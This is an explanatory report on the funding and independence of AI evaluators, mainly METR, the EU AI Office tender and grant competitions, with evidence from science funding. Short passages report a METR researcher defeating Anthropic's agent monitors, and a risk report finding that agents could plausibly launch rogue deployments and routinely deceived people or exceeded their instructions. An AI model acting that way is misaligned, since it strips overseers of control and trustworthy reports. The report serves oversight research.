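Donations have since allowed METR to pay more. The highest-paid person on its 2024 tax return received less than $275,000, including pay from a related organisation. By March 2026 METR was advertising a research post at $285,548 to $503,116, according to Jobera's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026). METR's *Careers* calls its base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". But METR, like the government institutes, has no shares to offer, and for someone choosing between METR and Anthropic, Anthropic's shares may be worth more than the salary.

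Higher pay has not solved the problem. In 2026 Barnes, now METR's chief executive, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised substantial funding. METR had about 35 employees at the time, up from 20 in early 2024. The $71 million works out at about $2 million per employee, so METR could not spend it quickly.

METR did make some progress on hiring in the spring of 2026. It recruited researchers from leading PhD programmes, moved some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs and hired an experienced chief operating officer. AI can't yet fill the remaining staffing gap. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

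The shortage limits how much scrutiny METR can offer. Gyges argues that 35 people could not even record what Anthropic's thousands of employees are doing, let alone check it. However, METR can find a serious flaw without matching a developer's headcount. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software the company uses to catch its AI agents misbehaving, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. A small staff is a bigger handicap when watching a company continuously, because a few people must then choose what to ignore.

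### Donors who own shares, and colleagues who are friends

In September 2026, Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately relied on Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who has an interest in Anthropic. The post drew nearly 5 million views. Protos reported the claim without checking it.

Parts of it are well supported. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and later put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth more than $7 billion. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, is the founding partner of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is the main channel for charitable funding of AI safety. Open Philanthropy had funded ARC, where METR began.

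The connection to METR's current budget is weaker. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is among the donors METR thanks on its website. Gyges found $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded, and suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up about a seventh. That makes Coefficient Giving a significant indirect donor, but it doesn't show that METR relies on Moskovitz.

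Moskovitz replied that the Anthropic shares are all in the foundation and bring "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to that organisation. Moskovitz's reply addresses the charge of personal profit, but the foundation still has more to give away when Anthropic's share price rises. This seems unlikely to tempt anyone at METR to soften a report, since a single report would have to move the share price, and the gain would then have to reach METR through several separate grant decisions.

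A shared outlook is a more likely source of bias. Many of the donors, evaluators and safety staff at developers belong to, or have been close to, effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has given heavily to AI safety. They may agree on which risks matter and which companies deserve trust without anyone pressuring them. METR could then measure everything honestly and still be slow to question assumptions the whole group shares.

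*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. Joe Bak-Coleman's criticism is aimed at the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that METR helped launch. He applies METR's own test to these members, asking how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the charities and evaluators had the same ties to them. The comparison is a fair test of public trust, which is Bak-Coleman's main concern, but it is less fair to the donors' motives, because few of METR's funders want the public to think that AI is safe.

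A follow-up paper, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examined the forum's standard for independent evaluations, to which METR's staff contributed. It found that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. These gaps in the employment check are easy to fix. Pending job offers are probably the most serious, since they give a particular person a reason to please a particular company.

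In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley that also hosts some developers' staff. More than 200 people from non-profits, universities, industry and government use Constellation each week, according to The Impact Job's *All Employers*. Some people have gone on from Constellation's programmes to jobs at METR, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

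Gyges credits METR with candour but says it understates the problem. An accountant with such ties to a company would have to withdraw from auditing it. Gyges also notes that Holden Karnofsky, the former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and that several prominent METR employees once held senior roles at Coefficient Giving. Gyges was responding to a plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's. Amodei had compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. METR has since put a team inside Anthropic.

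The comparison with accountants is useful but hard to apply. Accountancy has many thousands of qualified people, so a firm can easily replace a conflicted one. AI evaluation has a few hundred, many of whom trained at the developers or share an office with people who work there. METR also draws on the developers for expertise. Barnes worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, and Tom Cunningham, a senior economist who joined in 2025, came from OpenAI. If METR refused to hire anyone with friends at a developer, it would have even fewer candidates. It could still keep people with close personal ties off particular assessments and move to an office of its own.

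METR's *Updates* page lists eight evaluations, reviews and monitoring tests of individual companies from March to early November 2026, six concerning Anthropic and two concerning OpenAI. The simpler explanation for this imbalance is that Anthropic has let METR in more often. Critics could take the imbalance as a sign of closeness, but METR's review of Anthropic's monitors was unflattering. Whatever the reason, a company that lets METR in less often gets less scrutiny.

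### What the Frontier Risk Report left out

The Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in May 2026, is the best evidence of what an evaluator that takes no fees gives up for access. METR assessed the whole industry instead of a single model, asking whether AI agents working inside the developers could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

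Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which confidential facts it could disclose.

METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not have made one robust against a serious effort to shut it down. Part of the evidence came from eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, and they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions when tasks were hard. But METR knew of no agent that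 had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is also unusually frank about what METR conceded. METR wrote that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions.

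The largest concession was that a company could leave without anyone being told, at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether others left. A company with a lot to hide would have had more reason to leave than the others, and if one did, the published findings would have made the industry look better than it was, however carefully METR treated the companies that remained.

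METR also told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it accepted the removal of some interesting supporting details without comment. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which made it easier for rivals to take part together but spared the company with the weakest safeguards from public pressure.

METR has admitted that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. An evaluator should leave out claims it cannot defend. But METR listed this among the effects of its need for good relations, which suggests that it might have included a flattering claim with the same weaknesses.

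METR stands by its conclusions and regards the pilot as an excellent step towards a better model. That is reasonable, since there might otherwise have been no report at all. Without the silent exit, some of the four might have refused to join, and the public would know less about all of them. METR has also been open about the concessions, so readers can take them into account.

None of the four companies paid METR, so fees can't explain its restraint. A developer's control over access was enough to cause it. The better terms didn't last, and a month later METR again needed OpenAI's approval for its text, this time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

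According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR also proposed in October 2026 that developers let evaluators interview staff in private and publish promptly, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access. Developers can still decline, and they choose their own evaluators.

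## Competitive contracts and grants: the European AI Office's tender and other calls

The European AI Office can pay evaluators of its own choosing and, unlike METR, does not need a developer's invitation. The office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act lets it monitor developers, evaluate their models, and ask for safety measures or restrict a model's availability. In 2025 the office invited outside organisations to bid for contracts to help with this work. Charitable funders, the UK institute and the developers' own association also hold competitions for evaluation funding, which they mostly award as grants.

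### The European tender

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divides the work into six lots. Five each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way society uses AI. The sixth covers software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents.

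The first five lots involve similar tasks. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could contribute to harm and to set thresholds for when a test result should cause concern. It fits existing public tests into this framework and writes new ones. It designs a standard procedure and report template, and regularly briefs the office on new models, incidents and ways of drawing out a model's abilities. The office can also order more complex work, such as uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with AI than without it.

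The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* valued the tender at €9.08 million. According to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post urging safety organisations to bid, the tender allotted €1.8 million each to the lots on CBRN and loss of control, €2 million to cyber-attacks and €1.2 million to manipulation. That leaves about €2.3 million for the other two lots. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported that the tender launched on 17 July 2025, with bids due on 25 August. Funding came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

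The Commission used an open procedure, in which any eligible organisation can bid, and several American non-profits won work. FAR.AI, which does research on AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The group also includes SecureBio, SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in modelling AI risks, and three subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, leads the sociotechnical work with research institutes, a non-profit and academics from Leiden and Oxford. This team first met with the office in January 2026, and its project runs to the end of 2028. METR has a contract to advise the office on assessing loss of control, probably under the third lot.

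These contracts are small for the work they require. The CBRN lot comes to €600,000 a year, shared among six organisations. METR spent about $400,000 per employee in 2024, and at that rate the lot would pay for fewer than two people. The contractors therefore need donors and other clients to pay their experts for most of the year, while the Commission in effect buys some of those experts' time. This benefits the Commission as long as the other funding continues.

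The office needs outside help because it has few specialists of its own. It employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so the office is probably better at judging a contractor's hacking tests than its biology tests. The charity adviser Founders Pledge argues that the AI Office and its British and American counterparts must rely on outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates.

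### Who keeps the tests

The new tests will be "private to the Commission". Under the Commission's standard service contracts, the EU owns whatever a contractor creates for it, while the contractor keeps its rights in anything it already had. The contracts for these tests probably work the same way. SecureBio (2026), for example, is bringing its existing Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework and writing custom tests to fill gaps. It can presumably keep using the virology test elsewhere, but would need permission to use the custom ones.

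This secrecy makes sense because a regulator especially needs tests that developers cannot prepare for. But outside researchers cannot check a private test for mistakes. The contractor may also have to give up the test in 2028, and a new contractor would have to learn how it works from documents, without the people who wrote it.

The office could hire some of those people or renew the contracts early. Otherwise it will own tests that get easier for each new model and will have few staff who know how to repair them. The notice includes no separate task for updating the tests, although the office might be able to order this as extra work.

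### Grant calls

A grant usually gives the winner more freedom than a contract does, because the applicant proposes the project. The table compares three calls with the European tender.

| Call | Typical award | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office tender, 2025 | About €1.5m per lot on average | Three years | Work began in early 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | $0.3m to $3m | Six months to two years | Closed in July 2024 after $25m in grants |
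| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | $0.2m to $5m | Six months to two years | Closed to new applicants |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | Up to $0.5m or $0.6m | One year or less | Over $5m to 11 winners |

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, opened its first call in November 2023, seeking tests of whether AI agents could do difficult real-world work. One grant gave the Center for Open Science $1.7 million over two years to test how well models can evaluate, replicate and conduct research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Open Science LLM Research Benchmark*.

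Open Philanthropy launched the 2025 call because it thought the existing tests were too easy and the science behind them too weak. It wanted tasks that would take world-class experts days, and also offered money for research on evaluation methods and on giving outsiders safer access to models. Anyone could apply, though companies faced a higher bar. Applicants first filled in a form meant to take an hour, and those who passed wrote a full proposal meant to take two to six hours. Most applicants rejected at the first stage would get no feedback.

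The AI Safety Fund took much longer to announce its winners. Four developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several charitable donors set it up in October 2023 with more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund approached researchers directly for its first round, in 2024. The second round was an open competition that closed to applications in January 2025. That June the Meridian Institute, the independent body that ran the fund, announced that it was closing, and the forum took over the fund. The forum announced the winners on 11 December 2025, about 11 months after the deadline, though some may have heard privately before then. At METR's long-run rate, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would have roughly tripled in that time, so a test that looked hard in the application could have become easy before the money arrived.

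The change of manager also made the fund less independent. AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), one of the second round's calls, said that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticising them would not disqualify a proposal. Those assurances became harder to rely on once the developers' association took over, even if the selection process stayed the same. The fund also pays only for research on models already released, so it does not support testing before release, when a bad result could still delay a launch.

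The UK's AI Security Institute buys evaluation work as well as doing its own. Its *AISI Challenge Fund* offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The institute's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, has announced its first 60 awards and £27 million in total support. The programme funds research on making AI follow human intentions, so it doesn't pay for evaluation directly. But its backers include Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

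The institute's biggest known evaluation contract went to Rethink Priorities UK, part of a research group better known for studying how donors can do the most good. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms. Bidders had to be on a government list of approved AI suppliers. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price 20% and social value 10%. DSIT first estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million, and its final figure was £5 million.

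### A contract gap, worked through

Suppose an evaluation body has 20 researchers and costs $8 million a year, including pay, computing and rent. The numbers are invented, but METR was about this size in 2024. The body's income comes from two one-year contracts of $4 million, each of which pays for ten researchers. It also has $2 million in reserves. In December one client declines to renew, and a replacement contract would start in October, nine months after the old one ends. That gap is longer than the four or five months between the European deadline and Technopolis's first meeting, but shorter than the AI Safety Fund's 11 months.

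From January the body earns about $333,000 a month and spends $667,000. If it keeps everyone, its reserves run out at the end of June. Staff are entitled to two months' notice, so the director has to give ten people notice at the end of April, before knowing whether any new bid has succeeded. By July the body has ten researchers and no reserves. If it wins a contract in October, it has to hire ten people, and the best of those who left will probably have taken jobs with developers.

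The director could give five people notice sooner, at the start of January. They would leave at the end of February, and the other 15 would stay until October, when the body would have about $170,000 left. This is the safer choice, but it means dismissing a quarter of the researchers while the body still has most of its savings.

The team also has four finished sets of tests from the lost contract and two half-finished ones, which it had expected to complete after the renewal. Finishing those two would take three researchers four months and cost $400,000, a fifth of the reserves. Keeping the other four up to date might take two researchers all year and cost $800,000. The old client has stopped paying for this work and the next one will want its own tests, so a sensible director would probably abandon all six.

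Now suppose a standing core grant covers half the budget, the body earns the rest from two $2 million contracts, and it again loses one of those contracts.

| After losing one contract | Two $4m contracts | $4m core grant and two $2m contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $4m | $6m |
| Monthly shortfall with all 20 researchers | $333,000 | $167,000 |
| Time until reserves run out | 6 months | 12 months |
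| Reserves after nine months | None, and $1m short | $0.5m |
| Researchers the income can support | 10 | 15 |

With the core grant, the body can keep all 20 researchers until October. The director can also move some of them onto the unfinished tests, because the grant isn't tied to either client's work.

The result depends on the size of the contracts as well as on the grant. If the $4 million grant simply replaced one of the two large contracts, losing the other would still leave a $4 million gap. The grant also has to last, because a core grant that came up for renewal every year, at the same time as the contracts, would add a larger risk than the one it removed.

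A body like this is likely to lose contracts routinely. If each contract has a 70% chance of renewal every year, the chance of keeping both through three rounds of renewals is about 12%. Core funding makes each loss easier to survive, though it doesn't make renewal more likely.

Epoch AI's *Funders* shows a real mixture of this kind. Coefficient Giving gave the institute $8.5 million for general support in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI also does smaller paid projects, including consultations for the European AI Office in 2026. Before taking on a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes. It can afford to turn down a client that won't agree to this, whereas the invented body in June would find that very hard.

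### What competition has done for evaluators, and what people fear it does

Competition brings in new evaluators. Besides the 13 smaller firms that bid for the UK contract, an individual researcher, Matthew Kenney, won $397,350 through Open Philanthropy's 2023 call to test whether AI agents can speed up AI research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Matthew Kenney Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking*. Algorithmic Research Group, which Kenney founded, then received $1.05 million for the same kind of work, according to Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking* (2024). A fixed budget for one institute would probably not have reached either of them.

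The same bodies still win repeatedly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 winners, including FAR.AI, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights. Less than two months later, all three were in the group that won the European CBRN lot. Half of that group's members had grants from a fund that developers helped to pay for, just as they began helping the regulator check those developers. The grants were modest and the fund also included donors' money, so the grants are unlikely to have kept anyone from criticising the developers. But a regulator that wants contractors with no such ties will have few to choose from.

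The calls also produced a variety of methods. Projects that won AI Safety Fund grants include studies of how people perform with and without AI tools, automated attacks on models' safeguards, and software that monitors AI agents for signs of scheming. Competitive grants have paid for tests that governments use. According to Coefficient Giving, the British and American institutes soon included two products of the 2023 call, LAB-Bench for biology research and Cybench for hacking, in their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It is debatable whether a single well-funded team would have produced better tests.

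Supporters of competition also expect it to make evaluators more accountable, since a body that delivers poor work can lose its next contract. There is little evidence for this. Britain publishes bid numbers, scoring weights and prices, so the public can at least see how it chose the winner. But nobody outside the Commission can judge the quality of private tests. Buyers also can't easily punish poor work if there are few other evaluators to hire.

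Personal ties also make fair competition harder. In its 2023 call, Open Philanthropy gave METR's tasks as an example of an eligible project. It disclosed that Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, was married to Paul Christiano, the founder of the centre where METR began. Cotra now works at METR. Open Philanthropy was right to disclose the connection, but in such a small field the people judging proposals will often know the people who wrote them.

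The effort wasted on losing bids is better documented, at least in outline. More than 100 proposals competed for the AI Safety Fund's 11 grants, and 17 of the 18 bidders for the UK contract got nothing. If each AI Safety Fund proposal took two weeks to write, which is a guess, the losers together spent more than three years of working time. Funders can avoid much of this with short applications, such as Open Philanthropy's one-hour form. Studies of academic science have measured how project funding affects researchers, but there are no comparable studies of AI evaluators so far.

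Funders can also change their plans unexpectedly, even after applicants have written proposals. Coefficient Giving, one of the field's largest donors, closed its call on AI governance in January 2026 and reassigned staff to look for gaps themselves, with no date set for another round, according to its *Request for Proposals*. In February it stopped taking applications for a call on forecasting, then told applicants that it was winding down the fund behind the call and would probably support fewer projects than it had announced. Neither call was for model evaluation, but evaluation bodies that apply to such calls face the same risk.

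Evaluators could plausibly abandon tests after delivery, but there is little evidence so far that they do. Tests go out of date however their makers are funded. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories by the time Open Philanthropy wrote its 2025 call. A grant of a year or less leaves little time for updates. After 2028, the European contracts will provide better evidence of whether evaluators abandon their tests.

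Competing evaluators have cooperated in the known cases, although critics of competition also worry that rivals will hide their methods from each other. FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI bid together for the CBRN lot when they could have bid against one another. Epoch AI and METR worked together on a software engineering test in 2025, even though both seek money from many of the same donors. Evaluators may still keep their best ideas out of joint projects, which would be hard to detect.

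The documented secrecy comes from the client. SecureBio is writing biology tests for the Commission and probably can't share them with the UK institute. If the institute wanted them, the Commission would have to agree to share them, or Britain would have to pay for its own.

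## Stable and project funding compared in science

Academic science offers better evidence on funding than AI evaluation does, because thousands of research groups are funded in different ways and economists can trace their publications and careers. Many university researchers receive ongoing core funding, called block funding, from their employer and also win competitive project grants from public funders. This lets economists compare what similar scientists do with each.

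### Room to fail

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared leading American biomedical scientists with different kinds of support. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, had appointed 73 of them as investigators in the mid-1990s. The rest had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder.

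HHMI appointments lasted five years, and the NIH's main grant today lasts four or five. The two funders differed more in how they treated failure. HHMI was lenient at the first review, usually renewed investigators at least once, and gave those it dropped time to wind down. Its investigators could also change projects freely, while NIH grant-holders had to show progress on the project they had proposed.

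Scientists good enough for HHMI would probably have done well anyway, so the economists compared each scientist's output before and after the appointment, and gave more weight to the NIH scientists whose earlier careers looked most like those of HHMI investigators. They estimated that HHMI's support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, and were more likely to change the direction of their research. One would expect people taking bigger risks to produce more of both the highly cited and the little-cited papers.

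The study has two main weaknesses. HHMI may have spotted promise that did not yet show in a scientist's record, which no weighting can correct for. HHMI also gave its investigators more money and prestige along with more freedom, so the study can't separate the effect of patient funding from the effects of money and prestige.

Manso proposed a theory of why patience should matter, which this example with invented numbers illustrates. A scientist has a known method that produces a good result in 80% of years. A new method is equally likely to produce a good result every year or never work, and the first year will show which. The table gives the average number of good years out of five.

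| Funding rule | Known method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Money stops at the first bad year | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Five years guaranteed | 4.0 | 4.1 |

A scientist whose funding ends after one bad year should stick with the known method. If funding is guaranteed for five years, trying the new method is slightly better, because the scientist can return to the known one if the first year fails.

More recent work suggests that making a grant longer has little effect by itself. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, surveyed professors at the 150 American universities and colleges with the most research money. They asked each professor how a hypothetical grant, with its size and length varied at random, would change their work. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they had tenure (a permanent post). Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15%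 to 30% altered the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

The professors also cared much more about a grant's size than its length. Myers and Tham modelled the value of a grant as proportional to A^0.8 × D^0.2, where A is the amount and D is the number of years. Doubling the money raises the value by 74%, but doubling the time raises it by only 15%. The average professor would give up about $50,000 for an extra year.

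These answers are about imaginary grants, and people may behave differently with real ones. They also come from professors who expect to win other grants, so the end of any one grant matters less to them. The results don't contradict the HHMI study, since HHMI offered a much bigger change than an extra year. They suggest that a funder who only extends the same kind of grant from two years to three will get little of HHMI's effect, particularly if the recipients have insecure jobs.

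### Choosing the best proposals

HHMI picked its investigators through fierce competition, so its success is no argument against choosing people by competition. Competition can also help to choose projects, as Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018) found in Japan in *Funding model and creativity in science*. Japanese professors have traditionally received a modest annual allowance from their universities, and can also apply for competitive grants. Wang and colleagues asked scientists who had published papers between 2001 and 2006 where the money for the work had come from, and analysed replies from 1,399 professors of various ranks.

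They used the journals each paper cited to measure its novelty. For each pair of journals in a paper's references, they divided the number of times papers that year had cited the pair together by the number expected by chance. A paper scored highly for novelty if some of its pairs were rare. Scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2.1.

Competitively funded papers scored 0.35 higher on average, but the advantage was found among higher-status researchers. Competitive funding was associated with scores about 0.6 higher among associate and full professors and about 0.3 lower among assistant professors. Scores were 0.4 higher with competitive funding among men and about 0.55 lower among women. The difference between researchers at Japan's seven most prestigious universities and those elsewhere followed the same pattern, but it could have been due to chance.

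The researchers then tried to work out whether competition had picked more novel projects or made the winners more inventive. They asked whether each project had gone as planned, reasoning that if it had, the grant probably hadn't changed its course. Competitively funded projects that had gone to plan were more novel, and the advantage was not significantly larger among those that had changed. Competition therefore seems to have helped mainly by choosing novel ideas. Assistant professors did especially badly in projects that had changed, perhaps because they felt bound to deliver what they had promised.

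Wang and colleagues admit that their way of separating the two effects is rough. They also studied only projects that led to a published paper. If scientists took bigger risks with core funding and failed more often, the study would have missed the failures and made core-funded work look less novel than it was. Only 5% of the papers, about 70, had a woman as the responding author, so the estimate for women is uncertain. Japanese universities are also unusually hierarchical, so junior researchers elsewhere may have an easier time with reviewers.

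Evidence on how well reviewers choose projects is mixed. NIH projects with better review scores later produced more citations and patents. But reviewers in another study gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and the scores of projects just above and just below the NIH's funding line differed by less than reviewers could reliably judge. Competition probably rejects weak proposals well but ranks strong ones poorly.

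### The cost of applying

Competing for project funding takes up scientists' working time. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 285 researchers who had submitted 632 proposals to Australia's main medical research funder. Each proposal took an average of 34 working days to prepare, and the funder received 3,727 proposals in 2012. The paper estimated the total time at 550 working years, worth AU$66 million in salaries, or 14% of the money available. Only 21% of proposals won funding.

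Australian applicants who spent ten more days on a proposal were no more likely to win, and those who had submitted several proposals couldn't predict which of their own would succeed. In *To Apply or Not to Apply*, von Hippel and von Hippel (2015) also found no benefit from extra time among American astronomers and psychologists. *The impact of funding deadlines on personal workloads, stress and family relationships*, a separate survey of 215 Australian applicants by Herbert, Coveney and colleagues, found that 97% gave their proposals priority over other work.

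All these figures rely on people's memories of how long they had spent, and only some universities passed on the Australian survey. But a larger British study reached a similar figure using a different method. In *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members for four British funding schemes. An average application cost about £24,400 in people's time, or 2.9% of the sum requested. Only 23% succeeded, so there were more than three failed applications for each successful one, and the total cost came to 13% of the money awarded. Applicants bore 89% of that cost.

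The same calculation gives a worse result for the AI Safety Fund, which accepted only about one proposal in nine. If each proposal took time worth 2.9% of the amount requested, as in Britain, applicants together spent time worth about a quarter of what the fund awarded.

Some of the time spent applying was useful. In a survey by Pollitt and colleagues, 85% of applicants said that applying had helped them develop new collaborations, and 80% said it had sharpened their thinking. Only 11% of the people contacted replied, and those with strong feelings about grant applications may have been more likely to reply. But the finding on collaboration fits the European AI Office's tender, where several evaluators bid jointly.

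Shorter forms have had mixed results as a remedy so far. The Australian funder cut the number of fields in its online form, but applicants still spent 614 working years on proposals in 2014, according to Medical Xpress' *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (2015). A smaller Australian scheme went further and asked for short proposals. These took about seven days to write, and applicants heard the result within six to eight weeks, according to *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*.

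But the smaller scheme's grants were tiny. Its four rounds awarded about AU$1.2 million in total to 21 of 228 eligible applications. Applicants spent roughly 135 days for every AU$100,000 awarded, compared with about 28 days for the main funder in 2012. Short proposals speed up decisions, but they save little effort if they attract many applicants for small sums.

### Losing the people who know how things work

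A research team knows more than it writes down. A technician may know which machine gives false readings or why the lab stopped using a certain procedure. New people learn this tacit knowledge mainly by working with those who have it. If a grant lapses and the technician leaves, the lab has to rediscover some of it, even if funding later resumes.

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, measured how many people leave. They studied NIH grants that were eventually renewed, about a fifth of which had a gap of more than 30 days before the new money arrived. They matched the staff of 1,800 laboratories to American tax and employment records, and compared people in laboratories with gaps to people whose funding continued without a break.

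Funding gaps did the most harm in laboratories with a single major grant. Five years after their grants came up for renewal, the share of people with no recorded job in the US had risen by about 8 percentage points in laboratories without gaps, and by an estimated 3 points more in those with gaps. The effect was largest, at 6.1 points, among graduate students and postdocs, who are young researchers usually on temporary contracts. Faculty, many of whom had long-term posts, were hardly affected. About half of those who dropped out of American employment because of a gap seem to have left the country, and most of them published less afterwards. Those who kept working in the US earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued.

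Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. In interviews, laboratory heads said staff start looking for work when they learn the money is uncertain. One said a technician had already taken another job by the time the grant came through. Another's university had to warn staff six months ahead if their funding was not secure. So the harm probably begins before the money runs out, and a funder could prevent some of it by deciding earlier.

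The study assumes that people in both groups would have had similar careers without the gaps. Their careers looked similar beforehand, and the laboratories with gaps had published slightly more, so delays don't seem to have fallen on weaker teams. The estimate probably understates the full harm of insecure funding, because people in the comparison group had also worried about renewal. It also leaves out grants that ended for good.

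People in laboratories with more than one major NIH grant showed no measurable harm from a funding gap, because they had another source of money to pay salaries while they waited. That second grant was usually competitive too, so standing core funding is only one way to get this protection. In the invented example of a 20-person evaluator that loses a contract, having three or four smaller contracts ending in different years would also have reduced the harm, although the staff would have spent more time applying for them.

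### Comparing whole countries

Otto Auranen and Mika Nieminen compared eight countries in 2010 and found no clear link between how competitive a country's funding was and how efficiently its universities produced publications, according to Wang and colleagues. The sample is small, the countries differ in much besides funding, and publication counts are a weak measure of quality. The benefit of choosing better projects may roughly offset the time that applicants lose, but this comparison is too coarse to show whether it does.

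### What carries over to AI evaluators

Only part of the HHMI result, the most famous of these findings, applies to evaluators. HHMI wanted discoveries, and its investigators made more of them partly by changing direction. For an evaluator that tests each new model, a change of direction can break a series of measurements that took years to build. Myers and Tham also found no sign that longer or larger grants would make researchers pay more attention to accuracy or reliability, which evaluators need most in routine testing.

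The freedom to fail matters more when an evaluator is inventing new kinds of tests, because nobody knows in advance whether they will work or whether they will soon be too easy for models. METR could abandon its trial of AI coding tools, but an evaluator with a one-year contract would have more reason to choose a familiar kind of test that it is sure to finish on time, even if that test will soon be out of date.

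Slow grant competitions do more harm in AI evaluation than in biology. According to Tham and colleagues, a successful first application to the NIH can take 8 to 20 months to bring in money. Biologists can usually still run the experiment they proposed after such a wait, but an evaluator's test may be out of date by then. The short Australian scheme shows that competitions can be faster, and deciding within two months removes much of the problem.

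Longer funding also has a drawback. The professors in the survey said that longer grants would make them less concerned with working fast. Evaluators, however, have to work around developers' release dates, which may keep them quick even if their funding is secure.

The need to keep tests secret is harder to reconcile with competition for grants. An evaluator that describes a test in a proposal risks a leak that may make the test useless, whereas a scientist's idea keeps its scientific value even if a rival publishes it first. Some reviewers will also have worked for AI developers or hope to work for them. Funders could ask applicants about their team and past work instead of the details of their tests. But this favours organisations with a track record, and the Japanese study gives some reason to worry that newcomers with unusual ideas already do badly in competitions. Core funding largely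 avoids the problem, because the evaluator doesn't have to describe each new test to outsiders before building it.

The findings on staff probably apply best to AI evaluators, and understate the risk to them. Many of the scientists who left in Tham and colleagues' study ended up earning less, whereas an AI evaluator's staff can often earn far more at a developer. A threat to their contracts gives them a reason to take an offer they might already have been considering. They also know things that are hard to write down, such as how to get the best performance out of a new model and how to notice that a model has cheated. When they leave, some of this knowledge goes to the companies the evaluator is supposed to check, along with a good idea of how the evaluator tests them.

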